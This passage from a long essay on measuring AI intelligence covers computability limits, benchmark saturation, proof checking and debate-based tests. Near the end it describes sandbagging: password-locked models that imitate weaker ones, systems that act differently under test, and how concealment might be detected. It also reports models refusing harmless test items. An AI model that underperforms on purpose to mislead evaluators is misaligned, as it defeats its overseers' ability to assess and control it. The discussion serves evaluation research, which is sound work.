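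No result yet shows whether those five items are in the right order, and the evidence from solved items of similar difficulty is mixed. The six strongest models succeeded on 78% of their attempts at a 237-bit item but never solved the 192-bit one. For the 237-bit item, Qwen3-14B had needed a hint that spelled out two lists, which stronger models could recognise for themselves. The calculated difficulty can also be too high because the search missed a hint of fewer bits.

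Ten items are too few to locate the limits of a strong model. GPT-5.6 Sol got 27% of its attempts right in this range and solved two of the ten items on most attempts. The 95% interval for two out of ten runs from 3% to 56%, so its true success rate could be well above one third. The results for the Anthropic models are harder to interpret because three of them often refused to answer. Their safety filters had perhaps misclassified the strange sequences as attacks. Hernández-Orallo allowed other models to answer in their place, and these gave roughly two fifths of Claude Fable 5.1's replies.

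The rule against rival answers also failed for three of the 51 certified items, where the visible part fit a simpler pattern than the intended one. One of them used only the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but the Fibonacci numbers in the visible part all had a single digit, so the ordinary Fibonacci sequence fit too. Removing the three items strengthens the correlation with success to −0.84.

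### What depends on the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo repeated the process with two other language models as reference machines. As with universal intelligence, the choice affected the result.

| Reference machine | Unquestionable items | Certified items | Correlation with success | Hardest certified item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | −0.79 | 380 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | −0.53 | 190 bits |
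| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | −0.72 | 187 bits |

The same item can have very different difficulties depending on the model used to measure it. The item with the reversed months has a difficulty of 50 bits under Qwen3-14B, which needs only a three-word hint, but 114 under Qwen3-8B and 128 under Phi-4-reasoning, which need the whole rule. The range of difficulties beyond GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks to just 178 to 187 bits with Phi-4-reasoning and doesn't exist with Qwen3-8B.

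The examinees' order hardly changed between the three reference machines, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. This supports comparisons between models that are far apart in ability. But all three machines have similar designs and learned largely from human writing, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a very different reference machine would produce a similar order.

The unit depends on human culture, though not on human performance. The items are in English and draw mostly on Western knowledge, and a phrase adds little to the measured difficulty if people often write it. A system that reasoned well but knew little about snooker or restaurant ratings would get a low score. Hernández-Orallo suggests using other languages and reference machines to change this.

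C-test ONE largely overcomes Dobrev's objection that nobody could generate the items, since a language model now proposes candidates and the examiner no longer has to go through every program. His other main objections still apply. The examinee continues a sequence and cannot experiment, and an examinee who gets four out of five terms right receives no credit. As a next step, Hernández-Orallo proposes using small games and measuring their difficulty by the complexity of a successful strategy.

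Testing stronger systems will also require stronger reference machines. Hernández-Orallo combined his three by assigning each item the lowest difficulty obtained with any of them. This increased the number of certified items to 62, but Qwen3-14B was still the only machine that could certify the ten hardest. He expects that a series of increasingly capable machines may be necessary, each extending the scale beyond the previous one's range.

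## What cannot be computed or proved about a level

Stronger reference machines could extend C-test ONE to harder items. Other obstacles to grading a system are mathematical, and progress in AI won't remove them. They concern four tasks: computing a score, deciding whether a program has reached a level, writing a program that reaches it, and proving that the program does. The definition of the level determines which obstacles apply.

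### Computing the universal intelligence score

Legg and Hutter's score weights each environment by its Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. Proving that the score itself is uncomputable requires one more step, because a sum can be easier to calculate than its separate terms.

A tester can approximate the score by estimating complexity. These estimates only ever fall, so estimates of the weights only ever rise. The tester also needs a list of environments, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no algorithm can determine which programs define proper probabilities, because a program may stop making predictions partway through a history. The tester can keep such programs on the list and count the rewards they give before they stop. An agent's estimated score then rises towards its true value and never exceeds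 it.

Suppose a program could also compute the true score. Suppose too that an environment gives the full reward of 1 whatever the agent does, and that its estimated complexity is 20 bits. If its true complexity were even one bit lower, the agent's true score would exceed the estimated score by at least $2^{-20}$, or about one millionth. So the tester waits until the gap between the two scores is less than $2^{-20}$. If the estimated complexity is still 20 bits at that point, the true complexity must be exactly 20 bits.

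The same method would work for any environment that always gives full reward. For every string, one such environment displays the string, and its complexity differs from the string's by at most a fixed number of bits. A program that computed the score would therefore let us compute the complexity of every string to within a fixed error, which is impossible for the same reason that computing it exactly is.

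Legg suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Levin complexity or with Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Speed prior". Both account for running time, which makes the complexities computable. He also found this intuitive, since people wouldn't usually call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. However, the change produces a different score, which could rank agents differently. Genewein and colleagues report that versions of AIXI with a speed prior are computable but still impractical.

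None of this affects Elo ratings or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which a computer calculates from recorded results.

### How closely a program can follow AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can compute AIXI's actions, whatever the reference machine. If some program could, one could write an environment that runs it alongside the agent. The environment would give no reward as long as the agent's actions matched the program's, and full reward at every step after the first mismatch.

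This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some initial probability, say one in a million. While AIXI acts as the program predicts, it gets no reward, and it eventually expects almost none. But the environment has predicted everything correctly so far, so its probability is still at least one in a million. In that environment, a different action would bring full reward from then on. Once AIXI expects less than a millionth of the full reward from continuing as before, it does something else. The program then fails to predict AIXI's action, which contradicts the assumption.

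Some uncomputable quantities can still be approximated by an *anytime algorithm*, which gives a provisional answer whenever someone stops it. Its answer will be close to the correct one if it runs long enough, but its output doesn't show when that has happened. Kolmogorov complexity can be approximated this way. Leike and Hutter consider the existence of such an algorithm the minimum requirement for any ideal agent that is supposed to guide practical research.

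AIXI in its original form, with an endless life, doesn't meet the requirement on every reference machine. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and increasingly accurate estimates may never show whether they do. The other is that the original definition counts only the rewards in futures that continue forever, and no finite calculation can confirm that a future does. An agent following this rule would also make odd choices, rejecting a reward of 1 if the environment ended immediately afterwards but accepting a tiny reward followed by an endless future with no more rewards.

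Leike and Hutter solved both problems by counting all rewards and accepting any policy whose expected reward is always within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best. This version has an anytime algorithm, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the result for any initial probabilities that a program can approximate from below.

The algorithm still can't signal when it has come close enough. To show that this can't always be avoided, Leike and Hutter designed a reference machine that gives a special environment a weight of one half. The environment can send the agent a message encoding a number $n$. One action then earns a reward of ½ per step. Another earns 1 per step if the $n$th program on a certain list halts, but otherwise the environment eventually ends and the action earns nothing. The two actions' overall values always differ by at least 1/8. An agent that stays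 within 1/9 of the best possible value therefore has to choose correctly for every $n$, which would solve the halting problem.

A list of AIXI's responses to histories of up to 90 steps covers only finitely many messages, so a program can store it and still come close to AIXI's discounted score. If the agent knows which computable environment it is in, and that environment never breaks off, a program can also calculate a nearly optimal policy by ignoring rewards in the very distant future. The difficulty comes from having to allow for every environment at once.

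### Deciding whether a program has reached a level

Even if a level doesn't involve Kolmogorov complexity, there may be no general way to decide which programs have reached it. The halting problem shows this for Dobrev's first formal version, in which a life is an endless series of independent games and success is the long-run average.

Suppose that the pass mark is 0.7, that a good program $G$ averages 0.8, and that a program that always makes the same move averages 0.5. For any Turing machine $M$, one can write an agent $A_M$ that follows these rules:

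1. Before each move, run $M$ for one more step.
2. If $M$ has not halted, make the move that $G$ would make.
3. If $M$ has halted, make the same fixed move forever.

If $M$ never halts, $A_M$ plays exactly like $G$ and averages 0.8. If $M$ halts after $N$ steps, the agent plays well for $N$ moves and badly from then on. Its average after $n$ moves is roughly

$$0.5 + \frac{0.3\,N}{n},$$

which approaches 0.5 as $n$ grows. The games are independent, so the early victories give no lasting advantage.

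$A_M$ therefore passes if $M$ runs forever and fails if $M$ halts. A program that could decide for every agent whether it passes could also decide for every machine whether it halts, which no program can do. The same proof works with other numbers, as long as some program reaches the level and one that repeats a single move doesn't.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues noted in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that recognising superintelligence is undecidable, which follows from Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

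Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that some traits of a machine don't depend only on its inputs and outputs. Two programs can compute the same function at different speeds or with different numbers of states. Anyone can check whether a machine has exactly 20 states by counting them. Fox concludes that it may be possible to decide whether a machine is intelligent, since a definition of intelligence may refer to running time or structure.

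This is a fair objection to relying on Rice's theorem alone, but requiring quick answers wouldn't make the level in the example decidable. $A_M$ runs only one step of $M$ per move, so it is almost as fast as $G$. The level is undecidable because $A_M$ runs forever and its behaviour can change at any time.

Dobrev's 2022 definition has the same problem, because closeness to the best policy depends mainly on long-run success. Hibbard's game with time limits also has it, since a predictor passes only if it eventually stops making mistakes. A predictor could copy a good one until $M$ halts and then output 0 forever.

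The effect on universal intelligence is smaller. The total reward in each environment is limited, so an agent that starts playing badly after a trillion steps may lose very little reward. No program can decide in general whether $A_M$ and $G$ have exactly the same score, but the difference may be too small to matter.

### Impossible and infeasible

This argument fails for a finite life. If a life lasts 100 games of at most 1,000 steps, it makes no difference what $A_M$ would do after step 100,000.

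The agent's computing time also needs a limit. Otherwise an agent could run $M$ to the end before making its first move, and the tester would never know whether to keep waiting. Dobrev set a time limit for the environments but assumed that the candidate program never hangs. He mentioned that a maximum number of steps could be added, but left it out because he wasn't concerned with efficiency at that stage. With such a limit, his exam becomes a finite calculation, and a computer could in principle find any candidate's exact score.

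In practice, the exam of 2005 could not be run in full, because its environments include about $10^{230}$ deterministic machines. If there were one computer for each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, and each had tested a billion billion environments per second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested about $10^{116}$, a negligible fraction of the total.

The calculation is *infeasible*, a problem that a better method can sometimes get around. Here, a random sample of 1,000 environments already gives a useful estimate of the average. Deciding the level of every $A_M$, however, is *impossible*. For the endless version, no finite test could settle every case, because $A_M$ and $G$ behave identically until $M$ halts, which could happen after any number of steps.

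Hibbard's finite levels are also infeasible to compute. The predictor and evader each have a finite number of states, so their game must eventually start repeating, and the tester can check whether the predictor makes any mistakes in the repeating part. This works for every predictor and evader, but the number of evaders soon becomes far too large to test them all.

| Measure | Can a program find the exact level of every candidate? |
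|---|---|
| Elo ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes, from recorded results |
| Dobrev's exams with finite lives | Yes in principle, if computing time is limited, but infeasible |
| Hibbard's finite levels | Yes in principle, but soon infeasible |
| Hibbard's levels with time limits | No |
| Closeness to Dobrev's best policy | No |
| Universal intelligence | No |

Any real computer has finite memory, so questions about its behaviour over unlimited time are also decidable in principle. Without outside input, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory has about $2^{64{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, so waiting for a repetition is useless as a test.

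The distinction applies to building AI as well as testing it. Dobrev says his 2022 program formally halts but is too inefficient to use unless the computer is infinitely fast or the world is extremely simple. He hopes others will make it work in real time. This might make an infeasible program practical, but it could not make the best policy computable.

### How large a predictor has to be

A level could also require a program to master every environment up to a certain complexity. Legg examined the simplest case, predicting a sequence of bits, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) and later in his thesis. As in Hibbard's game, a predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg puts no limit on its computing time or how much data it may see.

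For any predictor, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. The program for this sequence runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction, like the evader in Hibbard's game that contains a copy of its opponent. For example, suppose a predictor starts with 0 and then always predicts that the last bit will be repeated. It predicts 0, so the first bit is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second bit is 0. The result is the very simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Guessing randomly doesn't help much, because the sequence can always continue with the bit that the predictor is less likely to choose.

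The program that generates the sequence consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its output. If $p$ is the predictor and $\omega$ is the sequence, then

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Every predictor therefore fails on a sequence that is at most slightly more complex than itself. If a predictor can learn all sequences with a complexity of up to $n$ bits, its own complexity must be at least about $n$ bits.

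Legg also showed that a predictor need not be much larger than this. Let $h$ be the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that keep producing output forever. A predictor that contains this number can run all the programs in parallel until $h$ of them have produced enough bits. It then predicts the next bit from the first one whose output matches the sequence so far. Eventually only programs that run forever can produce enough bits, and those that generate a different sequence drop out at their first mismatch. Storing $h$ for $n = 1{,}000$ takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the code has a fixed length. So a suitable predictor exists for every $n$, but nobody has a general way to find $h$, because that would require knowing which programs run forever.

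Under this result, a small predictor can still learn many complex sequences, but it must fail on some sequence whose complexity is about the predictor's own size. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times, records the results as bits, and repeats the record endlessly. The sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn it.

Only sequences that are extremely slow to compute force a predictor to be large. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first $n$ bits in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large enough $n$. After seeing $n$ bits, this predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and uses the first one whose output matches to predict the next bit. For $n = 100$, the limit of $2^n$ steps is about $10^{30}$, which would take a computer running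 a billion billion steps per second about 40,000 years. Any sequence that people could compute for long is therefore probably within the limit. However, the predictor itself is infeasible to run, since it may need more than $10^{60}$ steps for $n = 100$.

A similar restriction returns if the predictor also has a time limit. Suppose it can use at most a million steps for each prediction. Reversing each predicted bit takes almost no time, so the predictor fails on a sequence that takes only slightly more than a million steps per bit to compute. Legg concluded that very general predictors have to be complex in this broader sense too. He extended his results to agents that act and earn rewards, because these agents have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

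These limits apply to levels that require success in every environment of a class, as Hibbard's do. Dobrev's 70% pass mark and Legg and Hutter's average both allow some failures, so a program can score well despite the sequences it can't learn. Current AI models are also unlikely to be too small to reach high levels. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits, far more than the minimum for a level of a thousand or even a billion, though this doesn't mean that it has reached such a level.

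### What a formal theory can prove

Suitable predictors exist for every $n$, but Legg showed that beyond some value of $n$, a developer cannot write one and prove that it works. His proof resembles that of Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which puts a limit on the complexity that a formal theory can prove a string to have.

If a formal theory proves only true statements and can express "predictor $p$ learns every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$ bits", a program can go through the theory's proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes this statement for some predictor, and print that predictor.

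The search program contains the axioms, a proof checker and the number $n$. Only $n$ varies, and it takes few bits to write. Suppose the fixed part takes 1,000 bits and $n$ is 10,000, which takes about 20 bits to write. If the search succeeded, the program would describe a predictor in about 1,020 bits. But a predictor that can learn every sequence of up to 10,000 bits must have a complexity of about 10,000 bits. The search therefore can't succeed, so the theory contains no such proof.

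Infinitely many predictors have the required ability for each $n$. Above the bound, a developer could write one by luck or experiment but could not prove in the theory that it worked. Adding axioms can raise the bound, but the extended theory has its own bound.

Legg estimated the bound to be on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable theories and reference machines, but gave no calculation. Even Shen's higher figure for the related bound on strings would be small compared with the size of a modern AI system.

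This limit also depends on sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Legg's short predictor for faster sequences has a proven, very general ability, as do Hibbard's predictors for evaders with a fixed time limit. A theory can therefore certify very powerful predictors if the level limits the environment's computing time.

The halting argument also gives a different kind of unprovable case, which can occur even at a low level. Let $M$ be a machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, $M$ runs forever and $A_M$ plays exactly like $G$. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. The axioms might therefore be enough to prove that $G$ passes but not that $A_M$ does, even though the two agents always make the same moves. Most mathematicians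 would still expect $A_M$ to pass, because they believe the axioms are consistent.

### Proofs and evidence about particular programs

Nobody would write an agent like $A_M$ by accident. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge makes a similar point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), its reply to Alfonseca and colleagues. CSER says it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Undecidability rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but engineers usually want to know about a particular program. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

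Some programs in this field have simple proofs, such as the argument that Dobrev's TD2 has the best possible long-run success in deterministic games. Engineers have also proved that entire operating systems meet their specifications. CSER adds that developers can design programs to make such proofs easier.

A proof about the level of a large trained model would be much harder, even if no theorem rules it out. An operating system has a specification that lists what it should do, whereas a level of intelligence covers behaviour in a huge range of environments. Developers also don't design each part of a neural network for a known purpose. CSER itself warns that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences. However, Genewein and colleagues note that limits from complexity theory often concern only the worst case, and that approximate solutions can do well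 with far less computing power.

Legg expected that developing very general predictors would eventually have to become mainly experimental, because the theory would be too difficult to work with. A random sample of environments can give a good estimate of a system's average score, however intelligent the system is. But a sample that leaves out part of the set cannot confirm success in every environment, which Hibbard's levels require. If a system succeeds in all of 1,000 randomly chosen environments, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that it would fail in less than about 0.3% of the full set. Test results also apply only to lives of the length tested, since an agent like $A_M$ could change its behaviour one step later.

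## Testing a system more capable than its testers

Sampling can estimate a system's average score, but only if the tester has tasks that the system sometimes fails and a way to mark its answers correctly. Both conditions become harder to meet once the system is better than the people who write and mark the tests.

### Tests that fill up

A test is *saturated* when the best systems get nearly full marks, so it can no longer show which of them is better. FrontierMath Tier 4, the research-level mathematics problems that form the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, saturated quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for GPT-6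 Astra. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

These percentages come from very few problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a set of 43 problems, two of them public, and scores normally cover only the other 41. In the June results, Fable 5 therefore solved about 36 problems and GPT-5.5 about 31. Astra's 98% corresponds to 40, so a better system could beat it by at most one problem. The 95% confidence interval for 40 out of 41 runs from 87% to 99.9%, so the score is consistent with a system that fails one such problem in ten or one that almost never fails.

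Saturation also depends on the answer key being right. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of them, including 19 of the original 50 in Tier 4. If the official answers to all 19 were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on that tier. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted these problems and still missed errors, so a tester can't assume that a strong system is wrong when its answer differs from the official one.

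ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which it carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with this kind of setup. The 0.1-point difference is almost no help in judging how much better the newer model is, because both scores are at or near the maximum. The standard setup still left room to measure an improvement.

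When a system gets a full score on a test, testers can sometimes learn more by measuring something else. ARC Prize also counts how many actions a player needs. Astra used fewer than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Action counts can rank two systems that both finish every game, at least until both approach the fewest actions a level allows. But they rank systems only within these games, which have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not regard a full score as proof of AGI.

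### Why replacements get more expensive

The usual response to saturation is to write harder questions. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. In their model, a question's power to separate the best systems is

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z),$$

where $\theta$ is the question's difficulty and $c$ is the ability of the best systems. The function $\phi$ has its peak where the two are equal. The number $z$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. A question therefore contributes little if it is far too easy, far too hard or widely known.

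The test's validity, $B$, is the sum of these contributions. The random error in a score has a variance proportional to $1/B^2$, so halving the validity quadruples the variance. The square is a modelling choice. In item response theory, halving the information only doubles the variance. Under either model, a fixed test gets less precise as systems improve.

Only the hardest questions are useful for testing a system more capable than its testers, and few people can write them. A question writer needs expert knowledge, an understanding of how AI systems fail, and the ability to defend an answer that other experts may dispute. Hiring ten thousand less skilled writers would mostly produce more easy and medium questions.

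Esposito and Zhang's evidence comes from the pay records of more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who train and evaluate AI through the platform micro1. They typically earn more per hour there than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience, so difficult evaluation work evidently costs more. But the data don't show how fast costs would rise once systems surpass the best test writers. Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that the rise gets steeper.

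The argument applies to tests for which people write both the questions and the answers. C-test ONE avoids much of this work by generating its items automatically. Testers can also use tasks whose solutions are easy to check, even if they don't know the solutions themselves.

### Hard to solve, easy to check

Factoring 8,051 by hand takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer. The same is true of much larger numbers. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number, about 270 decimal digits long, from a public list of challenges (*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, PostQuantum.com, 2026). Anyone can confirm the result with one multiplication, without trusting Claude or understanding the method.

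The multiplication doesn't show how much Claude contributed. AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. People had already factored an 829-bit number in 2020 without such agents. The result shows that Claude could factor this number with Weis's help, this software and a lot of computing power. It is weak evidence about Claude's ability in other fields, and it doesn't establish Claude's general level of intelligence.

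Mathematical proofs can be much harder to check than a multiplication. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

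Programs for this purpose are called proof assistants. In *Lean*, a widely used one, a mathematician or an AI writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language. Lean checks every step against fixed rules, so a long proof is as reliable as a short one. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes a system in which a language model proposes steps, Lean rejects the faulty ones, and the model uses Lean's error messages in its next attempt. The system attempted 353 open problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved results for nine of them, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

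People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the original problem. For example, if somebody writing a problem in Lean accidentally allows a number to be zero, the proof may be valid but prove a much easier statement. The blogger thezvi makes this distinction when discussing ten results that came with Lean proofs in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof.

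Checked proofs are strong evidence that a system can produce original mathematics, but estimating how often it succeeds also requires a count of its failures. The ten results cost about $2,000 in computing, and people helped the model turn them into manuscripts. An OpenAI researcher said the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems, but the list of successes doesn't show how many. For the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. The manuscripts form 372 families of results, or about one family for every eleven problems attempted. The average solution took three hours of computing, and longer attempts might have solved more problems.

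The age of an open problem doesn't establish its difficulty either. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, the mathematician Tao points out that Erdős's problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem that stayed open for 50 years may therefore have received very little attention. Some of the problems that an AI "solved" already had published solutions.

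A fixed list of problems avoids some of these difficulties. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Each is stated in Lean, and a system must prove or disprove it within a fixed budget. No one needs to know the answers in advance, and every failure counts. If one system solved 20 and another solved 35, the test would distinguish them even though no human had solved any. Once proofs become public, they may appear in later systems' training data, which would make comparisons with earlier systems unfair.

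Even the best mathematical results don't establish an overall ranking of systems. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra, when it came out, set a record on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the software engineering version.

### Answers that nobody can check whole

Much expert work has no formal statement and no quick check, but an evaluator may still be able to confirm a particular mistake in it. Suppose a long proof relies on the claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every whole number $n$. Checking it all might take days, but if a critic points to $n = 40$, the evaluator can calculate in seconds that the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the proof fails regardless of the rest.

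Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a test on this principle. They count an answer as correct if no critic can point to an error that the judges confirm. The models being tested write the questions, answer them and act as critics:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. Every other model can attack them, and the question is dropped if the judges confirm that it is unclear or that its author's answer is wrong.
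2. Each of the other models answers the question.
3. The author accepts each answer or names a specific fault. An explanation too incomplete to check also counts as a fault.
4. The two models may debate the fault for up to five turns each. The models not involved in the dispute then vote, and people decide if the vote isn't unanimous.

The results go into the Rasch model, where an AI model's ability is its strength at answering questions. A question's difficulty is its author's strength at setting questions and finding errors, plus an adjustment for that question.

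Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which gave 352 questions and 2,464 pairings of a question with another model. Of the 1,897 pairings that remained after the screening, the answering model won 1,226 and the model that wrote the question won 671. Only 44 disputes about answers went to people, all of whom had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. Human checking took about 90 hours, including some for the screening and preliminary experiments.

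The strengths at answering had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three existing mathematics competitions. Strengths calculated from part of the data also predicted 92% of the remaining outcomes, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. This is good evidence that the method measures mathematical ability, but weaker evidence that it can rank the best models. Four of the models scored above 80% on the competitions and the other four scored below 30%, so a method that only separated these two groups would still show a high correlation.

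Future human judges may be much weaker than the systems they test, so Marro and colleagues also tried replacing the human judges with weak models. The ranking hardly changed, even with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but people had decided so few of the outcomes that it had little room to change. In a separate, more informative comparison that used the stronger GPT-5.4 as the standard, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly but judged 95% of critiques correctly. At least in this experiment, GPT-3.5 was much better at recognising errors than at avoiding them.

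An answer can also survive because every critic missed its error. To look for such cases, Marro and colleagues compared answers to the same question that no critic had refuted. The answers contradicted each other in about 4% of the pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Among the four strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%. But this comparison would not find a mistake that both models made, because their answers would agree.

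The method depends on wrong answers containing faults that a judge can check locally. Marro and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason and warn against extending the method to ethics, creative writing or policy analysis. The method also depends on critics that are good enough to find the faults. If one system were far ahead of all the others, they could miss its errors and its score would be too high. Re-running the test with stronger critics could correct the score, but this is impossible if the system is already the strongest in the world. Such a system could also lose points for a correct answer that it didn't explain clearly enough.

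### Lower and upper bounds

A success shows that a system can do a task under the conditions of the test. Suppose a system succeeds in 300 independent trials, each with a task drawn at random from the same set. If its true success rate were 99%, the probability of such a run would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

and any lower rate would make it even less likely. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99%. One failure in the 300 would lower this bound to about 98.4%. The calculation doesn't depend on how able the tester is, provided that the marking is right and the system hasn't seen the answers.

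By the same arithmetic, 300 failures show with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than 1% *under these conditions*. They don't show that the system lacks the ability, because another prompt, better tools or more computing time might have produced successes. On ARC Prize's test, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard setup and the "low" setting for reasoning effort, but 99.9% with another setup. Repeating a test can also produce new successes. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of Epoch AI's two runs on Tier 4, but eight different ones in total.

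A system can also fail deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A tester without the password would have seen an ordinary weak model. Further training on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability. A system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

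Test results are better evidence that a system has reached a level than that it hasn't reached the next one. If system X solves 60 problems and system Y solves 40, X has demonstrated more ability, but concluding that X is more capable requires assuming that the test revealed a similar share of each system's ability.

### The partition theory of evaluation

Better prompts address only part of the problem, because the tester has limits too. Mahran's theory starts from the principle that a judge's verdict can't depend on a difference the judge doesn't perceive. The theory describes each judge and examinee by a *partition*, which sorts all possible inputs into groups, each made up of inputs that judge or examinee can't tell apart.

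In Mahran's worked example, each input is a solution to a problem. Each solution ends in a digit from 0 to 9, and its reasoning is either valid or flawed, so there are twenty possible inputs. The judge reads only the final digit, so it sees ten groups of two, each containing a valid and a flawed solution. In what Mahran calls the *echo test*, the judge sends a solution and accepts any reply with the same final digit.

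Suppose one examinee reads the digit and the reasoning, while another reads only the digit. Both always give the same valid solution, ending in the right digit, so the judge cannot tell which of them understands the reasoning. A third examinee mistakes every 8 for a 3, so it gives the same reply to both digits and fails on one of them. Passing the full test shows that an examinee distinguishes at least as much as the judge does, but not whether it distinguishes more. A failure shows a real gap only if the examinee was trying to pass.

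Adding a judge who reads the reasoning makes all twenty solutions distinguishable, so an examinee that understands the reasoning can now prove it. It can still hide this ability by giving the same replies as before and failing exactly where an examinee that reads only the digit would fail. A more discerning judge therefore raises the level that an examinee can demonstrate, but does not prevent it from pretending to be weaker.

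The theory's central claim is that an evaluation can certify only what the evaluator can distinguish. In the factoring example, a tester who could never factor a 270-digit number can still tell the right factors from wrong ones by multiplying them. The limit therefore depends on how well testers can recognise a correct answer, so they can certify abilities far beyond their own.

Distinguishing inputs also takes much less ability than solving problems. A program that copies its input passes every echo test but can't factor a number. Mahran accepts this and treats discrimination as necessary but not sufficient for competence. But under the theory's definitions, any language model that can repeat its prompt exactly already distinguishes every prompt, so its wrong answers come from a lack of skill, which partitions don't describe. The theory is therefore of little use for ranking two superhuman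 systems that both cooperate.

If a strong system answers exactly as a weaker one would, no test of its answers can reveal the difference, however hard the questions are, because identical answers provide identical evidence. Such tests therefore cannot set an upper limit on the system's ability. In practice, this matters only if real systems can imitate a weaker one that precisely. Mahran's theorem proves that suitable replies exist, but not that a system could work them out.

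In some experiments, concealment was imperfect or easy to disrupt. Mahran cites a study in which researchers added random noise to models' internal weights. Noise normally lowers scores, but it raised them significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark where the researchers had instructed the model to underperform. The theorem covers only tests that leave the system unchanged, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it suggests a way around the limit, at least for testers with access to the weights. A system that underperformed without being instructed to might respond differently, and there is less evidence on that.

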